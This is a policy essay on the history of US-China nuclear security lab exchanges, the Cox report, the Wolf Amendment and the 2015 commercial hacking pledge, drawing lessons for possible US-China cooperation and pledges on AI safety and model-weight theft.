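Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made most of the early contacts. He visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that few people knew how close Yang was to the founders of China's bomb programme.

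The United States also collected secrets on visits to China. Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to see China's test site at Lop Nur in 1982. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rocks for the laboratory to analyse. In 1990 Yang arranged a visit for five more Americans, and the Chinese knew that three of them worked on intelligence. According to Pan, a nuclear researcher writing in The Foreign Service Journal, what American visitors learned about the site's geology and tunnel depth later helped Washington estimate the size of Chinese explosions.

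After the Soviet Union collapsed, Hecker worried that China might guard its nuclear material as badly as Russia did. On a first visit in March 1994, he found lax or non-existent security at a civilian institute near Beijing. That October he took four colleagues to Mianyang in Sichuan, the base of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The academy carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week without telling its guests.

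Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, authorised a formal programme in July 1994. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust, but the State Department limited the work to arms control and nuclear security. Six agencies, including the Pentagon and the White House science office, supervised the programme.

### What the laboratories did

The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, took part in the exchange with the academy and a civilian research institute, the China Institute of Atomic Energy. No American money went to China, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* by Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's share of the work. In this it differed from the parallel programme with Russia, which was also much larger.

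The main project, in June 1998, was a demonstration at the institute of how to protect and account for nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault, real nuclear material and instruments that measure it without opening the container. The Americans supplied security sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. Linking these parts would let a guard see who had entered the vault and check whether anything was missing.

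The laboratories also worked on monitoring the nuclear test ban that both countries signed in 1996. In one project, they compared computer models that trace radioactive particles in the air back to their source. The Americans also proposed recording the tremors from mining in both countries, so that monitors could tell a mine blast from a small nuclear test. China's testing institute declined because it feared the data would help outsiders calculate the size of its past tests. A blast of known size shows how the local rock carries a shock, which lets analysts correct estimates made from old recordings.

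In August 1997, 18 scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing for a workshop on controlling nuclear exports. The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. Pan points out that Beijing built its export control system in the 1990s under American pressure and with American advice, and now uses it to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

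Both countries benefited from the cooperation without giving up any weapons. China gained modern security methods and contacts with more experienced scientists. The United States gained a rare view of a secretive weapons programme and some confidence that Chinese plutonium would be hard to steal.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and it wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. American scientists also discussed them with Soviet colleagues at unofficial conferences. In 1971 the two governments agreed to maintain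 their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use.

Chinese specialists asked Agnew for help with the same technology during his visit to Lop Nur. The Energy Department refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The treaty argument looks weak, since a lock isn't a weapon and China already had the bomb. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle.

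The technical objection to helping China install nuclear weapon locks was stronger. Moscow had heard mostly about the principle behind them, whereas the Chinese wanted practical help. Engineers put modern locks deep inside a weapon so that a thief can't bypass them. Explaining how to install one therefore requires discussing the warhead's design. Good locks might also have made China more willing to spread its weapons out and keep them ready to fire.

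By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with locks. They also concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Their Chinese hosts were keen to work on weapons safety, but the State Department's limits ruled it out.

### The Cox report and the Wen Ho Lee case

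In June 1998, the month of the Beijing demonstration, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In mid-October its staff learned that China had obtained design information about the W88, a warhead on American submarine missiles. The CIA had known since 1995, when a Chinese informant approached it with documents.

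The House Select Committee finished its classified report on 3 January 1999, so it had about 11 weeks for the nuclear part. John Spratt, a Democratic member, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the committee's record on nuclear spying was much thinner than its record on the satellite companies. The public version of the report appeared on 25 May and accused China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads. It judged that China could use the stolen information to build small modern warheads, but conceded that an exact copy of the W88 would be hard to deploy (House Select Committee, 1999). It also portrayed the laboratory exchanges as a pipeline for secrets, according to an analysis on the website of the USC US-China Institute.

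The evidence mostly supported the charge of espionage. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah for the director of central intelligence found that Chinese spies had obtained basic design information on several warheads, including the W88, and that this had probably sped up Chinese work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

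The evidence does not support the charge against the exchanges. The CIA learned of the W88 loss in 1995, before the programme's workshops began in 1996. The committee dated another theft, from Livermore, to the late 1970s. American officials also controlled the contacts closely from the start, according to *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*. The informal visits that began in 1978 are harder to rule out as a source, though nobody has shown that they were one. Hecker quotes a Stanford critique, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), which concluded that some of the committee's important facts were wrong and a number of its conclusions unwarranted.

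The case against Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, collapsed almost entirely. On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from the laboratory, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Lee. Prosecutors accused him of copying restricted data to an insecure computer, but never charged him with spying. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious, but notes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

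The Jeremiah panel had advised Washington not to end scientific contacts. Congress and the agencies discouraged them anyway, and Beijing cut off the American laboratories for several years. The physicist Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, complained that the committee had never tried to weigh the benefits of the contacts against their drawbacks.

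### The Beijing centre

In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, first wanted an American letter stating that the earlier work together had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get officials in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian insisted on both because the Cox report had humiliated China's weapons scientists too. Much of the Chinese public believed the accusations, and even friends and relatives of some scientists thought the scientists had stolen their achievements.

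The two governments worked around the problem by cooperating through China's civilian institute. In 2005 they held a second demonstration there that cost $6 million, according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). Brooks told reporters that, as far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in China, though the laboratories had held a similar one there in 1998. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

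The largest result was the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, which opened outside Beijing on 18 March 2016. Both governments paid for it, and four American laboratories contributed equipment and expertise. It can train about 2,000 people a year from China and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific, according to China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016). The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* noted at the time that the two countries were cooperating in every area except the military, which arguably mattered most.

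China still runs the centre, but official American involvement has faded. In 2018 the first Trump administration heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft of technology and possible military use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, now maintains an unofficial dialogue between experts, who met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026 (NTI, 2026). Thorpe, a fellow at the organisation, reports that participants agreed that humans must stay in the loop whenever nuclear facilities use AI. That is broader than the presidents' pledge in Lima, but the participants could not commit their governments to it.

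### The Wolf Amendment and the science agreement

In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds the science agencies, added a clause to a spending law, and Congress has repeated the clause in later ones. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. Congress later extended the ban to the National Space Council. The agencies can get an exception by certifying, after consulting the FBI, that an activity won't transfer sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses, and by notifying Congress 30 days ahead.

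The law therefore covers the White House office that handles AI research policy, which Kratsios heads and which helped write America's AI Action Plan. The same office helped supervise the nuclear exchanges in the 1990s, but today it couldn't run a joint AI safety programme with Beijing without a certificate or a new law. The clause doesn't name the Treasury, which negotiated the incident channel, or the Commerce Department, whose testers at CAISI would be the natural choice to compare methods with China. It also doesn't cover multilateral meetings, so the White House office could work with China more easily in those forums, which the administration dislikes.

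Congress's auditors found that the science office had violated the ban by spending about $3,500 to take part in talks with Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department maintained that Congress couldn't constitutionally stop the president from choosing who conducts his diplomacy.

The 1979 science and technology agreement, under which the laboratory visits first multiplied, lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December the two governments renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research. It no longer supports work on critical and emerging technologies, which Washington defines to include AI. The agreement doesn't forbid AI cooperation or bind universities and companies, but joint work on AI safety by government agencies would probably need a separate arrangement.

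### What AI laboratories could share

The nuclear exchanges suggest that some kinds of safety knowledge are much easier to share than others. The last column of the table is a judgement about the nearest equivalents in AI.

| Nuclear knowledge | What happened | Nearest AI equivalent | Risk in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding and counting material | The laboratories shared it | Protecting model files from thieves | Low |
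| The principle of a coded lock | Americans told the Soviet Union | The principle of a shutdown procedure | Low |
| Fitting a lock to a warhead | Washington refused China | Building safeguards into a particular model | High, since it exposes the design |
| Data that reveal past tests | China refused | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | High |
| How a good laboratory works | Visitors picked it up | How a company organises its research | Hard to judge |

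Protecting model files looks like the best place to start, because neither government wants criminals to steal a model that can plan cyberattacks. But while the United States never wanted to steal Chinese plutonium, its spies might well want a Chinese model, and better security would keep them out too. Better security would also do nothing for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Hecker's account complicates the last row. He thinks China was less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans built institutions that produce good science, because that knowledge stays useful after the secrets are out of date. The academy now has a staff of 23,000, its own graduate school and modern research facilities much like the American ones. A critic could conclude that the most harmless-looking part of the exchanges helped China the most, though Chinese students were learning the same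 habits at American universities. Many Chinese AI researchers have also studied or worked in the United States, so an exchange on safety would add little to what they already know about American ways of working.

The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes limiting cooperation to public research to avoid espionage. Its model is a complex-systems research institute that the United States and the Soviet Union helped found in 1972, where espionage never became a major problem because none of the work was secret. This approach would suit published research on making models reliable, but not work on the leading companies' newest models or tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons, because publishing those tests is dangerous.

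No choice of topic would protect a programme from a scandal elsewhere. The Cox committee began with satellites, and a comparable inquiry today could begin with smuggled chips, as in the Nvidia affair. Prindle described the value of the nuclear exchanges in a journal article the year before the Cox report appeared, but the article was one American manager's account and did not save the programme. An AI programme could publish a joint account every year, signed by both governments, of what each had learned and what it had refused to share. Officials trying to revive the programme after a scandal would then already have the written statement that Qian asked for and Brooks could not obtain.

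## The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The laboratory exchanges broke down over accusations of spying. On 25 September 2015, sixteen years after the Cox report, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets for its own industries. The G20 adopted the same rule seven weeks later. Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply by 2016, but in 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement is a close precedent for the AI pledges because it was also a political commitment about software, and it had no inspectors.

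### The threat of sanctions

American officials had complained about Chinese hackers for years, mostly in private. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, published evidence that a Chinese army unit had spent years stealing trade secrets. Beijing called the accusation irresponsible. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying followed within months and made it harder for Obama to press China on hacking.

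In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such American charges against foreign officials, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people who steal trade secrets online. At the end of August, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called such theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

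The threat of sanctions mattered more than the charges against the five officers had. The officers lost little except the chance to travel abroad, but sanctions could have cut a Chinese exporter off from American banks just as Xi arrived for a state visit. That month Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington to negotiate.

### What the two governments promised

The pledge appears in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). An act breaks it only if it meets four conditions:

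- A government carries it out or "knowingly" supports it.
- It is theft by computer.
- The thief takes intellectual property, trade secrets or other confidential business information.
- The purpose is "providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The pledge therefore still allows ordinary espionage. Earlier in 2015, American officials discovered that hackers, apparently Chinese, had copied records on about 22 million people from the government's personnel office. That theft would not have broken the pledge, and neither would stealing a fighter design for the Chinese air force or planting malware in a power grid. Washington wanted it this way because its own agencies spy on foreign governments.

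The Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same pledge in almost the same words. Another item covers theft of business secrets by any method, but says only that states "should not" do it.

Each government also agreed to answer the other's requests for help promptly, to investigate hacking from its own territory and to report what it found. Ministers would meet by the end of 2015 and then twice a year, and a hotline would handle problems with requests. The Chinese delegation would include the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service that American prosecutors later linked to commercial hacking. The ministers would review how well each side answered requests, but nobody was assigned to check whether either government was still stealing.

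Obama got a public promise from China to stop commercial hacking, which it had denied doing, and Xi avoided sanctions in return. This bargain differed from the one behind a joint doctrine because Washington offered no market or technology and only withheld a penalty.

### The G20 adopts the rule

G20 leaders met in Antalya, Turkey, on 15 and 16 November 2015 and affirmed in their communiqué that "no country should conduct or support" such theft for commercial advantage. Dropping the word "knowingly" made the rule slightly broader than the original, but replacing "will" with "should" made it weaker. Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's cyber norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. Britain had obtained a similar promise from Xi in October, and Australia and Canada did so in 2017.

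The G20 works by consensus, so China could have blocked the text, but it had already accepted the substance. Britain could negotiate its Manchester Compact the same way. If Trump and Xi agreed in Miami on a sentence about human control, Britain could put it to the other members in 2027, when the two hardest to persuade would already have accepted it.

The hacking rule spread to more countries, however, without anyone gaining a new way to check it.

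### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance comes from cybersecurity companies. FireEye searched its records from early 2013 to May 2016 for activity by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The records came from its investigations of hacked companies, the networks it monitored for customers and the data its products collected. It found 262 cases in which a group had broken into a victim's network, 182 in the United States and 80 in other countries.

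The monthly count covers active compromises, so a long intrusion apparently appears in several months. The count was more than 60 in February 2013, according to a Washington Post report quoted by China Digital Times (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, and most of it came before the agreement. The count dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thinks Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

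The counts for the last few months are probably too low. Mandiant reported a median of 146 days between a break-in and its discovery for 2015, so victims of a break-in in March 2016 might not have noticed it before FireEye published in June. This delay can't explain a decline that began two years earlier. FireEye's customers are also not a random sample of companies, and it counted break-ins, not the value of what the hackers took.

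Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported Chinese attempts on seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks after the agreement. FireEye describes a group that entered an American software company in 2012 and packaged data on a navigation project in 2014. The group returned in early 2016 and viewed files from the same project but took none, which arguably complied with the agreement.

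FireEye also found that navigation technology and similar data can be useful to both armies and companies. An investigator who can't see who uses the data can't establish commercial intent, which the pledge depends on.

### Why the intrusions fell

The agreement can't have caused a decline that began more than a year before it. American pressure is a more likely cause, since the Justice Department charged the five officers a month after the count of more than 70. James Lewis, a Washington cyber expert, said in November 2015 that the indictments had "an amazing effect in China". But Xi was also tightening his control at the time. He put himself in charge of a new internet security group in February 2014, and in June the Party expelled the retired general Xu Caihou, formerly one of the army's top commanders, for corruption.

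The timing fits Xi's anti-corruption campaign as well as it fits the indictments. Some hackers had been using state resources to steal for private clients, and Xi had his own reasons to stop them. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith, 2016) argues that American exposure of the hackers helped him do it. If Goldsmith is right, the two governments briefly wanted the same thing, and Xi could keep much of the promise by disciplining his own side.

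China's army reorganised too late to have started the decline in hacking. Its hackers moved into a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, and a FireEye manager told FCW that the move may have caused an "administrative lull". A lull could explain why the figures for spring 2016 were so low, but the figures would then be expected to recover.

Better concealment is harder to measure because FireEye can count only the intrusions it detects. American intelligence officials told The New York Times in 2016 that much of the hacking had moved from China's army to its intelligence agencies, which could claim to be stealing national security secrets. Some intrusions from those years did come to light later, as one would expect if hackers were hiding better. In December 2018, American prosecutors said that since about 2014 a group called APT10 had been breaking into companies that manage other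 businesses' computers. One such break-in can open the networks of dozens of clients, so fewer break-ins don't necessarily mean less theft.

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, attribute most of the apparent fall in hacking to concealment and the crackdown on freelance hackers. That seems right, though the reorganisation probably deepened the fall, and the threat of sanctions probably made Beijing more careful around the time of the visit. The written pledge may have contributed least.

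### How the pledge failed

The promise of mutual help failed early. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking several companies, after the department's requests to Beijing for help had brought "no meaningful response". One victim was Trimble, a California company that lost trade secrets about satellite navigation in early 2016, months after the hacking pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement, so the case didn't prove that it had broken that pledge.

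The accusations against the government itself came in 2018. In March the U.S. trade representative concluded that China was continuing its more than decade-old policy of hacking American companies for commercial information, Asia Times reported. In October prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers over thefts from 13 companies. In November the trade representative reported that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*. In December the APT10 charges linked two more hackers to the Ministry of State Security.

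China denied any role in the attacks. When reporters asked about the November findings, a foreign ministry spokesman referred them to a government white paper on China's protection of intellectual property. China's blanket denial is hard to believe, because the charges came from several separate investigations and Britain and other allies publicly supported the APT10 findings. Still, an indictment is only an accusation, and most of these defendants will never face an American court.

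By then the threat that had produced the agreement was no longer credible. The United States had used its cyber sanctions on Iranians, North Koreans and Russians, but never on China for commercial theft. The Trump administration considered adding sanctions to the December charges, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them to protect trade talks, according to a Washington Post report cited by Goldsmith and Williams. The administration had justified its new tariffs partly by citing Chinese theft, but it also wanted a smaller trade deficit and better access to Chinese markets. Beijing therefore had little reason to think that ending the hacking would end the tariffs, so the loss term in the deterrence formula no longer depended much on whether China cheated.

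### The talks and the hotline

Ministers met three times, in Washington in December 2015, in Beijing in June 2016 and in Washington again that December. At the first meeting they planned a practice exercise and guidelines for requests, according to USITO's *US and China Hold Cyber Dialogue*. CyberScoop reported that the hotline opened only at the third meeting, more than 14 months after the presidents agreed to set it up. The two governments agreed on the AI incident channel in September 2026, so with a similar delay it would not open until late 2027.

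The day after that meeting, Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, pressed the Chinese minister to fully honor the commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). After Obama left office six weeks later, Trump and Xi replaced the talks with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue. At its October 2017 meeting, apparently the only one it held, the two governments reaffirmed the 2015 commitments and promised to make full use of the hotline. Neither government has said publicly whether the hotline helped settle a serious case.

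### Whether it has any force today

The agreement never had legal force and now has very little political force, though neither government has formally withdrawn from it. It now serves mainly as a standard for accusations. In December 2018, for example, Britain said APT10's hacking broke China's promises to Britain and to the G20, but the G20 imposed no penalty.

American officials' concerns have also shifted to hacking outside the pledge, which covers only theft for commercial advantage. Since 2023, they have accused Chinese state hackers of preparing to disrupt American infrastructure and of spying through telephone networks.

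The pledge could in principle still apply to AI. A government would clearly break it by stealing an American model's weights for one of its companies, but not by stealing them for its army. The pledge would cover the distillation that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 only if the Chinese government had knowingly supported it and the answers a company sells to its customers count as confidential.

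### What an AI pledge could copy

The 2015 agreement was possible because it covered a narrowly defined act, Beijing found the penalty credible, and outsiders could see some of the cheating. The table applies these conditions to the AI pledges, and its last row is hypothetical.

| Pledge | Narrow act | Credible penalty | Outside observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Yes, though intent is hard to prove | In 2015, but not by 2018 | Yes, victims and security companies |
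| Human control of nuclear launches, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Human involvement in military operations, 2026 | No, since Bessent gave three versions | No | Almost none |
| No theft of AI models by either government | Yes | Possible | Yes, if the victim notices |

Washington could easily find a penalty for breaking an AI pledge, but it would be hard to make that penalty conditional. It already restricts chips and rented computing for reasons unrelated to Chinese promises about AI, so China would not escape those restrictions by keeping its word. The tariffs of 2018 had the same defect. A usable penalty would have to be an extra one, announced in advance and applied only if China broke the pledge.

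Outsiders could monitor compliance with the 2015 agreement because the victims owned the hacked networks and could hire investigators without asking Beijing. Breaking a promise about how a government runs its own missile forces or laboratories would leave no such evidence in the other country. An AI pledge would therefore be easier to monitor if it covered what each government does to the other. Colin Kahl's proposal that neither side use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command is such a pledge, although the evidence would be secret and the accuser might not want to publish it.

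A ban on stealing models would protect companies in both countries, and those companies would have a commercial reason to look for thefts, though a careful thief could still go unnoticed. Intelligence services on both sides would insist on an exception for national security, which could be used to justify stealing a frontier model because such models have military as well as commercial uses. To prevent this, negotiators would have to ban theft for any purpose, which the United States refused to do in 2015 because it wanted to keep spying.
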